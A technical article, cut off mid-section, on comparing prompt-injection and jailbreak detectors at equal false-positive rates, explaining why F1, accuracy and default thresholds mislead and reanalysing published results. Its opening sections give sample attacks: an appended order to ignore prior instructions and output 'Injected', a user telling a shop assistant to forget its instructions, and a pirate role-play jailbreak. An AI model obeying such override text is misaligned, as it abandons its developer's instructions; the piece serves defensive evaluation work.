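# Comparing prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors at equal false-positive rates

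## What a detector reports and what its threshold decides

A prompt-attack detector is a classifier that labels text sent to a large language model as an attack or as benign. Companies and research groups publish detectors with figures on how many attacks they catch, and developers use these figures to choose among them. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so the published figure depends on the publisher's threshold as well as the detector's quality. The shares of attacks that two detectors catch are comparable only if both detectors raise false alarms at the same rate on the same harmless inputs.

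### The attacks, and where the detector sits

Prompt injection exploits how applications assemble their prompts. A developer writes an instruction, such as to summarise the following passage, and the application appends outside text and sends both to the model as one string. The model cannot reliably tell the instruction from the appended text. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example in which the passage is the Declaration of Independence, but someone has added an instruction at the end to ignore the previous one and output the word "Injected". The model outputs that word instead of a summary. This is indirect injection, in which the foreign instruction arrives inside an email, a web page or a document. In direct injection, the user types it. For example, a customer tells a shop's assistant, which the developer has restricted to questions about orders,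 to forget its instructions and write a limerick.

A jailbreak instead targets the model's own safety training, and no application needs to be involved. For example, if the model refuses to write a string of swear words, the user might ask it to play a pirate who has never heard of any rules and to answer in character. Conversely, a prompt injection that gets a shop's AI assistant to write a limerick breaks no safety rule.

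Publishers define "attack" differently. Prompt Guard 2, a free detector from Meta, covers both injections and jailbreaks. According to its model card, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, an input is malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it could do harm or would succeed. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the company's detector does not detect jailbreaks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, also counts requests for harmful content as malicious, even when they contain no trick.

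The detector usually screens inputs before they reach the model, forwarding those it classifies as benign and blocking the rest, in which case the user sees a refusal. Jacob and colleagues distinguish between a detector that the developer of a single application runs on that application's queries and one that the company hosting the model runs on all incoming traffic. Detection is harder for the host because it also receives a vast amount of ordinary chat, nearly all of it free of injections, and each false alarm refuses a legitimate request.

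### What the different kinds of detector return

The most common kind of detector is a fine-tuned text classifier, a small language model trained further on texts labeled "attack" or "benign". Prompt Guard 2 and the detectors from Protect AI and deepset are examples. The classifier computes a probability for each label, and the probability of "attack" is the score. In the sample code on Meta's page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a text that opens by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. A developer who uses the detector as it comes may see only the label. By default, as Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* explains, this is the more probable label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

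Before using the score, an evaluator has to check which probability the software returns. Mozilla.ai's page on the deepset detector, *Deepset*, defines the score as the probability of the label INJECTION, even when the other label is more likely. If the software instead returned the probability of the more likely label, an obvious attack and an obviously harmless text could both score 0.99, and no threshold could separate them. The first version of Prompt Guard had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, so evaluators also had to choose which output to use. Jacob and colleagues noticed that it classified inputs such as "hello!" as injections and, after an exchange with its developers, used the "jailbreak" output to measure injection. Evaluators also have to decide how to score long inputs. Prompt Guard 2 can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Fomin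 split longer prompts into segments and kept the highest score.

A probe reads the internal state of the language model in place of the text. In Fomin's main set-up, the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, holds 4,096 numbers at the last token of the user's message. Logistic regression multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

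score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. The result is a continuous score, but computing it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

Prompted judges are general language models instructed to decide whether an input is an attack. Fomin told Llama-3.1-8B to reply SAFE or UNSAFE and always took the most likely next token, so the output was a word, not a number. Across four wordings of the instruction, the judge flagged between 11% and 93% of indirect injections and between 0.5% and 18.9% of benign prompts. An evaluator can therefore change the false-positive rate by switching wordings, but cannot adjust it smoothly.

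Some commercial services also return only a yes-or-no verdict. According to Microsoft's quickstart guide, Azure Prompt Shields returns a field named attackDetected, set to true or false, for the user's prompt and for each accompanying document. Such a service is a fixed detector, meaning one whose threshold the evaluator cannot change. The prompted judges just described are also fixed detectors, as is any detector known only through a published figure.

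### One threshold, then another

Suppose an evaluator runs a scoring detector on 100 attacks and 900 benign prompts and flags everything above 0.5. The numbers below are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Together, the two rates form the detector's operating point at this threshold on this dataset. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.711. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly, here 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%.

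The evaluator then raises the threshold to 0.9. The scores don't change, but the detector now lets through 20 of the attacks and 36 of the benign prompts it had flagged, because their scores fall between the two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 45 | 9 |
| TPR | 80% | 60% |
| FPR | 5% | 1% |
| Precision | 64% | 87% |
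| F1 | 0.711 | 0.710 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 95.1% |

F1 has hardly changed, although the detector now misses twice as many attacks and raises a fifth as many false alarms. Accuracy has gone up because nine in ten inputs are benign. The last two rows alone don't show how much the detector's behaviour has changed.

Precision and F1 also depend on the attack share, the fraction of inputs that are attacks. If the evaluator keeps the threshold at 0.5 but tests on 9,900 benign prompts of the same sort instead of 900, the 5% FPR produces 495 false alarms. Precision drops from 64% to 14% and F1 from 0.71 to 0.24. TPR and FPR do not change, so a comparison should rest on those two rates.

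Publishers do not always report a false-positive rate (FPR). On 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, Protect AI reports an accuracy of 95.25%, a precision of 91.59%, a recall of 99.74% and an F1 of 95.49%, but no FPR. Readers can estimate it from the other figures. If a is the share of prompts that are attacks, correctly flagged attacks make up 0.9974a of all prompts, missed attacks make up 0.0026a, and the stated precision implies false alarms of about 0.0916a. An accuracy of 95.25% means that missed attacks and false alarms total 4.75% of prompts, so a is about 0.504. False alarms are then about 4.6% of all prompts, and since only 49.6% of the prompts are benign, the FPR is roughly 9%. The same calculation is impossible for deepset's *deberta-v3-base-injection*, because its model card gives an accuracy of 99.14% but no precision or recall. deepset advises users who find the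 detector "trigger-happy" to collect legitimate examples and retrain it.

Nor does a threshold of 0.5 have any special standing. Jacob and colleagues ran the first Prompt Guard on their own benchmark at three thresholds:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

More than half of the false alarms at 0.5 had scores above 0.999, so the evaluators had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the FPR near 1%. A score of 0.999 from this detector therefore does not mean a 99.9% chance that the input is an attack. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) connect such behaviour with an older finding that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. A threshold of 0.5 can also be too high. Fomin's probe had an F1 over all datasets combined of 0.793 at 0.5 and 0.848 at 0.01, and readers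 of a results table could easily mistake that gain for a better detector.

### The ROC curve

In the invented example, if the threshold is lowered to 0.1, the detector flags 95 attacks and 180 benign prompts, for a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%. The example now has three operating points, which can be plotted with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. The threshold of 0.9 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 60%, 0.5 gives 5% and 80%, and 0.1 gives 20% and 95%. A threshold above every score flags nothing and gives the lower left corner of the graph, while one below every score flags everything and gives the upper right. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve connects the points for all thresholds, from one corner to the other. In this example it climbs steeply and then flattens. The curve for a detector that assigned scores at random would follow the diagonal.

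In practice, the evaluator stores the scores once and computes the TPR and FPR at many thresholds, as Jacob and colleagues did, then reads off the TPR at any chosen FPR. A fixed detector gives only one point on the graph.

AUROC, often just AUC, is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, counting ties as half. Connecting the example's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.942. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one attack and one benign prompt, and the attack scores higher in about 84,800 of them, again counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

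AUROC involves no threshold, so it avoids the problem that F1 has. However, it measures how well a detector ranks prompts, not how well it decides which ones to block. Akinrele and Gowda point out that a detector may rank attacks above benign prompts quite well overall and still be unfit for use, because in an application it has to allow or block each prompt without stopping too many legitimate ones. AUROC also averages over the whole range of FPRs, most of which no operator would accept.

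### What a public dataset can measure

The labels in a dataset determine which of these figures an evaluator can compute. Mixed datasets contain both attacks and benign prompts, so they support all of the figures, including the ROC curve. Two examples from Fomin's collection are the deepset prompt-injection dataset, with 546 prompts (37% attacks), and SafeGuard, with 8,236 prompts (30% attacks). Precision and F1 on such data depend on the dataset's share of attacks, which is probably far higher than in live traffic. A mixed dataset can also contain few benign prompts. In Fomin's version of BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections in emails, code and tables, only about 700 of the 15,000 prompts are benign.

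Attack-only datasets can measure a detector's TPR but not its false-positive rate. Examples include LLMail, nearly 10,000 injections written as emails for a public challenge, and AdvBench, 520 direct requests for harmful content. Accuracy on these datasets is the same as the TPR, so a program that flagged every input would score 100%. The deepset detector came close to flagging everything in Fomin's tests. It flagged 99.8% of harmful requests and more than 99.9% of indirect injections, but it also flagged 82.4% of the benign prompts, which an attack-only dataset would not have shown.

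On a benign-only dataset, accuracy is one minus the FPR. Fomin reports that the probe reached 82.6% accuracy on the Enron emails, so it flagged 17.4% of them. Such a dataset contains no attacks, so it can't provide a TPR or a ROC curve, a limit that Jacob and colleagues met when they tested their detector on chatbot requests alone. Benign-only datasets also differ in difficulty. Enron consists of ordinary office mail, while NotInject consists of hard benign prompts, which are harmless but contain words or forms typical of attacks. Akinrele and Gowda give "ignore" and "system" as examples. An FPR from NotInject shows how a detector copes with suspicious vocabulary, but it is a poor guide to how often the detector would interrupt everyday work. WildGuard, a content-moderation dataset, also contains harmful prompts, but an evaluator can use its benign part alone to measure FPR.

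Evaluators often combine an attack-only dataset with a benign-only one so they can calculate true-positive and false-positive rates and plot a ROC curve. In the combined data, anything that identifies a prompt's source also reveals its label. Fomin trained a simple classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using the language model's activations. It was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A detector trained on data from the same sources could therefore get an excellent ROC curve by learning to distinguish LLMail's emails from quiz questions.

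## How unequal false-positive rates change the ranking

Two operating points on the same data are sometimes enough to rank two detectors. If detector A catches 60% of attacks at an FPR of 3% and detector B catches 50% at an FPR of 5%, A is better at both rates. A would still catch at least 60% if its threshold were lowered to give an FPR of 5%, and B would catch at most 50% if its threshold were raised to give an FPR of 3%. But if A catches 60% at an FPR of 5% and B catches 50% at 3%, A may be better or may only have a looser threshold, and the evaluator can't tell which from these four numbers. The evaluator has to compare the detectors at matched FPR by moving a threshold until both have the same FPR on the same benign data.

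### One comparison before and after matching

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, compared the activation probe with three other detectors: Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard (a larger Meta model that checks conversations for harmful content) and Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge. For each dataset, Fomin trained a new probe on all the others and tested it on the one left out, a procedure called leave-one-dataset-out. Fomin measured the FPR on five benign-only datasets with about 41,000 prompts in total.

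The main results table shows the probe at its default threshold of 0.5. In an appendix, Fomin adjusted that threshold three times, each time to match the false-positive rate of a different rival. The table below combines both sets of results and gives the share of each kind of attack that each detector caught. "Extraction" covers attempts to make a model reveal a password it was told to keep secret.

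| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 6.8% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe, matched to Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe, matched to Llama Guard | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
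| Judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe, matched to the judge | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe beats Prompt Guard 2 by 23 percentage points on jailbreaks and 29 on indirect injection, but it also raises about 2,800 false alarms on the benign prompts, compared with about 160 for Prompt Guard 2. With its threshold raised to bring its FPR down to 0.4%, the probe trails by 28 points on jailbreaks and 17 on indirect injection. It stays ahead only on plain harmful requests, which Prompt Guard 2 isn't built to catch unless they also try to override earlier instructions.

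The other two detectors, Llama Guard and the judge, have FPRs closer to the probe's, so matching them requires a smaller change in the probe's threshold. The probe stays far ahead of Llama Guard on jailbreaks and indirect injection at an FPR of 3.0%. Its lead over the judge shrinks from 11 points to less than 3 on jailbreaks but is still 58 points on indirect injection. The main table already showed that the probe beats the judge on indirect injection, because it includes the probe at a threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, the probe catches 53.1% of attacks with an FPR of 3.7%, so it catches more attacks than the judge and raises fewer false alarms.

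In the paper's list of contributions, Fomin claims that at matched benign FPR the probes beat all three rivals on indirect attacks and on agentic attacks, which are injections hidden in the output of a tool that an AI agent has called. The appendix results support this for Llama Guard on indirect attacks and for the judge on both kinds. They contradict it for Prompt Guard 2, which catches 37.3% of indirect attacks, compared with the probe's 20.5%. On agentic attacks, the probe can be compared only with the judge, because Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard can't take tool descriptions as input.

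The two tables are not fully consistent. The probe catches 53.1% of indirect injections at an FPR of 3.7% in the main table but 60.4% at 3.0% in the appendix, though a stricter threshold can never catch more attacks. Fomin may have computed the tables on different samples or from different training runs. Given this 7.3-point discrepancy, a 3-point lead over the judge is too small to rely on. The reversal against Prompt Guard 2 is more reliable, since even the smaller of the two gaps is more than twice the discrepancy.

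Matching the false-positive rates at 0.4% also ranks the two detectors only at that rate. Prompt Guard 2 returns a score, so Fomin could have lowered its threshold until its FPR reached 6.8%, but the paper doesn't include that result. At 6.8%, Prompt Guard 2 would catch at least as many attacks as it does at 0.4%, but it might still catch fewer than the probe.

### Detectors that lead on detection rate alone

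Fomin also ran Protect AI's detector in the test where deepset's flagged nearly everything, using both with their default settings. The probe's figures in this test differ slightly from those above.

| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 82.4% | 99.8% | 96.6% | >99.9% | 100.0% |
| Protect AI | 4.2% | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100.0% |
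| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 6.5% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 79.0% |

Ranked by detection rate, deepset comes first in every category, tied with Protect AI on extraction. But its false-positive rate is 82.4%, and flagging that share of inputs at random would also catch 82.4% of the attacks in each category. deepset's detection rates are only 14 to 18 points higher than that. Its detection rates at a 4% false-positive rate are unknown because Fomin didn't raise its threshold.

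In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026), an independent researcher, tested detectors on 659 synthetic examples, each pairing a user's question with a retrieved document. The first Prompt Guard caught 90.0% of the attacks and Protect AI's detector caught 88.8%, a difference of about four attacks. But Prompt Guard's FPR was 69.0%, or roughly 236 false alarms on 342 benign examples, while Protect AI's was 7.0%, or roughly 24.

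Neither detector beats the other on both rates, but one can still show that Protect AI's is better without knowing any of its scores. Randomly flagging 10.7% of the inputs it lets through would catch another 1.2% of all attacks, raising its TPR to 90.0% and its FPR to about 17%. It would then catch as many attacks as Prompt Guard with a quarter of the false alarms. The same method is useful whenever one detector has a slightly higher TPR than another but a much higher FPR.

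### Why F1 does not repair the comparison

F1 does count false alarms against a detector, but how heavily depends on the attack share. Consider a program that flags every input. It catches every attack, so its TPR is 1, and its precision equals the attack share p. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = (2 × p × 1) / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

A program that flags every prompt as an attack gets an F1 of 0.46 when 30% of the prompts are attacks, 0.67 when half are, and 0.95 when 90% are. It can therefore get a respectable-looking F1 on many public datasets without distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts.

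Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluated their own detector, Gate, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. To check for data leakage, they shuffled the labels and got an F1 of 84.44%, the same score they calculate for flagging every prompt. That score implies that about 73% of the prompts are attacks. An F1 of 85% on this collection would be barely better than flagging every prompt.

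*AprielGuard* (2025), the software company ServiceNow's report on its detector of the same name, includes results below this baseline. ServiceNow built a benchmark of 4,326 agent workflows, 3,157 of which contain attacks. The attack share is again 0.73, so flagging everything would score 0.84. Only ServiceNow's own detector scored higher. Four of the other detectors appear below, with the flag-everything program for comparison.

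| Detector | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.84 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B (IBM) | 82% | 90% | 0.77 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 71% | 0.74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B (IBM) | 21% | 6% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode (Alibaba) | 13% | 1% | 0.22 |

Granite Guardian 3.2-5B has the highest F1 of the four detectors, even though it flags benign workflows more often than attacks, which is worse than guessing. Qwen3Guard has the lowest F1, although it flags attacks about 13 times as often as benign workflows. Neither catches enough attacks at a tolerable FPR to be of much use here, but F1 ranks them in the wrong order for telling attacks from benign workflows.

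The fault also affects good detectors. Goehausen and Sousa report Gate at two thresholds:

| Threshold chosen for | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Highest F1 with FPR at most 1% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 97.4% |

Both rows describe the same detector at two thresholds, but a buyer who took them for two products and compared F1 would choose the first. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count caught attacks, false alarms and missed attacks, so it weights a missed attack and a false alarm equally. The collection has about 8,850 attacks and 3,260 benign prompts. The looser threshold catches about 310 more attacks and raises about 105 more false alarms, so F1 goes up.

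The order of the two thresholds by F1 reverses when the mix of prompts changes, even though each threshold's TPR and FPR stay the same. When 30% of prompts are attacks, about the share in the SafeGuard dataset, the looser threshold has an F1 of 94.8% and the stricter one 96.5%. The two have equal F1 when about 46% of prompts are attacks. The share in real traffic is far lower. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the implied precision of one detector drops from 0.893 to 0.070 as the share of attacks falls from one in ten prompts to one in a thousand.

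Mozilla.ai's blog post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* shows how such figures mislead in practice. Its authors ran ten detectors on 11,250 emails from BIPIA that contain injections and 11,248 benign prompts from WildGuardMix, and reported F1, precision and recall. They gave no FPR, but the sizes of the two sets are enough to work it out:

FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision × (number of attacks / number of benign prompts)

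| Detector | TPR | Precision | F1 | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 82% | 0.93 | 0.87 | about 6% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 0.79 | 0.86 | about 26% |
| deepset | 100% | 0.64 | 0.78 | about 56% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 0.98 | 0.63 | about 1% |

Sentinel and PIGuard look equal by F1, but PIGuard raises about four times as many false alarms. deepset has a much higher F1 than Harm Guard, even though it flags more than half of the benign prompts. Harm Guard's F1 is below the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging everything, yet it catches nearly half the attacks at an FPR of about 1%. Without testing, we can't assume that more than a few of the other detectors would match that.

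The same post has a second test, which uses the same benign prompts but twice as many attacks (22,550 injections in tables). deepset's recall is still 1.00 to two decimal places and its implied FPR is still about 56%, but its F1 rises from 0.78 to 0.87 because there are more attacks.

The post concludes that PIGuard is strong against indirect injection and permissive enough to let benign prompts through. PIGuard's FPR of about 26% doesn't support the claim about benign prompts. The claim about indirect injection has better support. At a matched FPR of 1%, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ranks PIGuard first of fifteen detectors on BIPIA, with 95.1% of attacks caught. A comparison at unequal FPRs can identify the best detector, but readers can't know whether it has until someone compares the detectors at the same FPR.

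Giving each detector the threshold that maximises its F1 doesn't solve the problem either. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier that assigns the same score to every example gets its best expected F1 by labelling them all positive. A worthless detector tuned this way would therefore have an FPR of 100% and an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of attacks in the test data. Better detectors would have whatever FPR maximised their F1 at that share, and these rates would generally differ.

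Other summary figures have related weaknesses. Akinrele and Gowda found that several models that looked strong on AUROC or macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign prompts, were much less attractive at low FPRs. Some models that had not led on those figures caught more attacks at an FPR of 1%, 5% or 10%. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak detectors, averages FPR, two measures of attack success, added delay and memory use into one score. One filter in its leaderboard scores 0.00, the worst possible, on one attack measure and a perfect 1.00 on FPR. Its average is 0.62, close to the 0.65 for Llama Guard when used to screen prompts. An evaluator can't tell from these averages how many attacks each detector would stop at the same FPR.

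### Why 0.5 is not the same setting for every detector

Using a threshold of 0.5 for every detector does not equalize their false-positive rates, though evaluators sometimes defend comparisons on that basis. The detectors from deepset and Protect AI were both built from the same small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, yet at their default thresholds they had false-positive rates of 82.4% and 4.2% on Fomin's benign prompts.

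Detectors can score the same prompt differently partly because their training data contain different proportions of attacks. Suppose a phrase is three times as common in attacks as in benign prompts. A detector trained on equal numbers of each would put the odds of an attack at 3 to 1, a score of 0.75. If only a tenth of the training data were attacks, the odds would be 3 to 9, a score of 0.25. Both detectors have learned the same fact about the phrase, but at a threshold of 0.5 only the first flags it. Some developers also weight the two classes during training, as Fomin did, which shifts the scores in a similar way. Overconfidence adds to the problem by pushing many scores close to 0 or 1.

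*GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector built from several small neural networks, whose scores were informative but shifted away from the default threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold alone raised its F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. The test set had only 50 prompts, so the exact gain is uncertain. Even so, if a rival had beaten this detector at 0.5, its lead would have come mainly from the badly placed threshold.

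Even for a single detector, the threshold that maximises F1 varies with the data and can be far from 0.5. Goehausen and Sousa trained Gate five times, each time on a different four-fifths of their data, and chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a held-back portion for each version. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 on the test data stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. In Fomin's tests, the F1-maximising threshold for the probe ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on jayavibhav, a mixed dataset of jailbreaks and injections.

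Document length matters too when a detector splits a long text into windows and keeps the highest score. If each window of a benign text has a chance p of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the chance for a text with N windows is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, a text of 10 windows has a 10% chance of a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a 2,000-word document into 402 windows, which raises the chance to 98% under the formula. In the paper's tests, the FPR at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose with document length, while the AUROC was still 0.998 at 2,000 words. The detector ranked long documents almost perfectly, but the threshold was wrong for them. A detector that reads the whole document at once would not accumulate false alarms across windows, so the two could have equal FPRs on short prompts and very different ones on long emails.

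### How often the rate is missing

Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate (FPR) requires knowing their FPRs, which publishers often leave out. Goehausen and Sousa collected published results for competing detectors and charted which metrics were available. F1 and recall were the most common and FPR was the rarest, though the text gives no counts. Lakera Guard had results on the most datasets of any commercial detector. They found figures for it on seven of their datasets, but no FPR for three of those.

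ServiceNow's report gives only a pooled FPR. Its table for ten public attack datasets gives recall for the four that contain only attacks and F1 for the six mixed ones. On WildJailbreak, one of the mixed datasets, a Granite Guardian model has an F1 of 0.95 and AprielGuard 0.96. In Fomin's copy of that dataset, 90.5% of the prompts are attacks, so if the labels are the same, a detector that flagged every prompt would also score 0.95. The table doesn't show whether either model did better than such a detector on the benign prompts.

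On all ten datasets pooled, AprielGuard catches 92% of attacks at an FPR of 11%, while Prompt Guard 2 catches 77% at 17%, so AprielGuard does better on both measures. Llama Guard 3 catches only 37%, but at a lower FPR of 4%. At that FPR, AprielGuard might still be far ahead, or its detection rate might drop as steeply as it did for Fomin's probe. The figures in the report don't rule out either possibility.

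### The case for comparing detectors as they come

One objection to matching false-positive rates is that people deploy detectors at their default thresholds, often without seeing a score. The publisher's choice of threshold is part of the product for these users, and a detector with excellent scores but a useless default will work badly for them. Fomin's result for deepset is a fair warning to anyone who planned to use that detector at its default threshold.

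A comparison at default settings shows what will happen if a developer installs each detector unchanged and receives inputs like the test data. The evaluator has to report both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, because the developer will experience both and couldn't see the trade-off from detection rates alone. At Fomin's rates, if 100 of 10,000 inputs were indirect injections and the rest were benign, the probe at 0.5 would stop about 67 of the injections and Prompt Guard 2 would stop about 37. But the probe would also refuse about 670 legitimate requests, compared with about 40 for Prompt Guard 2. That is more than 20 extra refusals for each extra injection stopped. A bank might accept that for an agent that can transfer money, but a shop probably wouldn't for its chat assistant.

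The same comparison can't show which detector better separates attacks from benign prompts, or which one the developer should choose if they can adjust the threshold. It also gives publishers an incentive to ship low thresholds, since lowering the threshold often raises the reported detection rate or the F1 score on attack-heavy data.

Defaults are also a less reliable guide to deployment than the objection assumes. According to Goehausen and Sousa, Lakera advertises an FPR as low as 0.1–0.2%, but that figure comes from an internal benchmark with the detector calibrated for each customer. The third-party figures they cite for Lakera Guard imply an FPR of 12.4% on NotInject's hard benign prompts and 17.4% on the benign part of WildGuard. Goehausen and Sousa compete with Lakera, and both datasets may be harder than most customers' traffic. Still, customers with calibrated detectors don't run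 them at the operating point in the public tables.

The objection hardly applies to Fomin's probe. Fomin released the code but no trained probes, so there is no default threshold, and 0.5 is only the usual convention for turning a probability into a label. Anyone who built such a probe would have to choose a threshold, and if they could accept no more false alarms than Prompt Guard 2 raises, the row at 0.4% shows what they would get.

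## Choosing the false-positive rate at which to compare

An evaluator comparing two detectors at equal false-positive rates (FPRs) has to choose the rate. Published comparisons use rates from 0.05% to 10%, and the choice can change which detector performs better. The evaluator therefore needs a false-positive budget, an FPR that no detector in the comparison should exceed. A sensible budget depends on the traffic the detectors will receive and on what happens to flagged inputs.

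### From traffic to a budget

Precision follows from the TPR, the FPR and the attack share p:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign inputs. The table shows what three false-positive rates mean for a detector that catches every attack and for PromptShield, the 8-billion-parameter detector that Jacob and colleagues trained and tested on their benchmark of the same name.

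| FPR | False alarms per million inputs | Precision at a TPR of 100% | PromptShield's TPR | PromptShield's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 2.0% | not reported | at most 2.0% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9.1% | 94.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50.0% | 65.3% | 39.5% |

If about 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, then at an FPR of 5%, 49 of every 50 alarms are false even for a detector that catches every attack. At an FPR of 0.1%, PromptShield misses about a third of the attacks, but the share of its alarms that are false drops to three in five.

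Small differences in FPR matter more as attacks become rarer. In *PIDS-Bench*, when the share of prompts that are attacks drops from one in ten to one in a thousand, the precision of a fine-tuned DeBERTa model falls from 0.893 to 0.070. The precision of a second detector, based on the smaller model DistilBERT, falls from 0.813 to 0.038. At the lower attack rate, the first detector raises about 13 false alarms for each attack it catches and the second about 25. Those precisions imply FPRs of roughly 1.3% and 2.5%, and both detectors have an F1 above 0.98 on the benchmark's ordinary test data.

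The number of false alarms per caught attack is

(FPR / TPR) × (1 − p) / p

This is an average, and each extra attack caught adds far more false alarms as the FPR rises. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, raising PromptShield's FPR from 0.05% to 0.1% catches 178 more attacks per million inputs and adds 500 false alarms, about 3 for each extra attack. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% adds about 18 false alarms for each extra attack, and going from 0.5% to 1% adds about 71. An operator who would refuse ten harmless requests to stop one more attack should therefore stay near 0.1%, while one who would refuse a hundred could go to 1%.

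Few operators know what share of their inputs are attacks, and that share probably differs a lot between an agent that reads public web pages and a chat assistant for staff. They can still set an FPR budget, because nearly all inputs are benign and the number of false alarms is therefore close to the FPR times the volume. A service that receives 100,000 inputs a day and has staff to review 50 alarms a day needs an FPR of about 0.05%.

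The acceptable false-positive rate also depends on what happens to flagged inputs. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would want to block 3% of harmless use, which is about the rate of the first Prompt Guard at its default threshold. If flagged inputs only go to a slower and more expensive model, or to a person, the operator can accept a higher rate. Akinrele and Gowda suggest deferring in this way when a detector is unsure about an input.

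For agents, a false alarm on one tool output can interrupt the whole task. An agent that reads 20 tool outputs during a task, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 18% chance of at least one interruption. At 0.1% per output the chance is 2%, and at 5% it is 64%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore reports both the FPR per tool output and the share of attack-free tasks in which the detector flagged at least one output.

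Operators who run several detectors together need a false-positive limit for the whole set. The organisers of the email challenge behind the LLMail dataset tuned each of their defences to an FPR below 5%. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports a later check on 1,000 Enron emails, in which a text classifier raised no false alarms, two versions of the TaskTracker detector flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and a prompted judge flagged 5.0%. Flagging every email that any defence flagged gave an FPR of 10%. Independent false alarms would have given about 14%, so the defences flagged the same harmless emails more often than they would have by chance. Comparing this stack with a single detector limited to 5% would be unfair to the single detector.

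Finally, a budget derived from traffic applies only to benign data that resemble the traffic, not to a set of hard benign prompts.

### Budgets that change the winner

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests four jailbreak detectors that, like Fomin's probe, read a language model's internal state. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, the changes that a prompt would cause in the model's parameters during training. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts. For comparison, the paper includes a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

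They ran all five on four open chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes, translations into Zulu, role-play templates and persuasive paraphrases. They set each threshold on real chatbot prompts, for target FPRs of 1% and 5%, then measured the FPR on 500 other such prompts (the realised FPR). The TPRs below are averages over the twelve families, with Llama-3 as the chat model.

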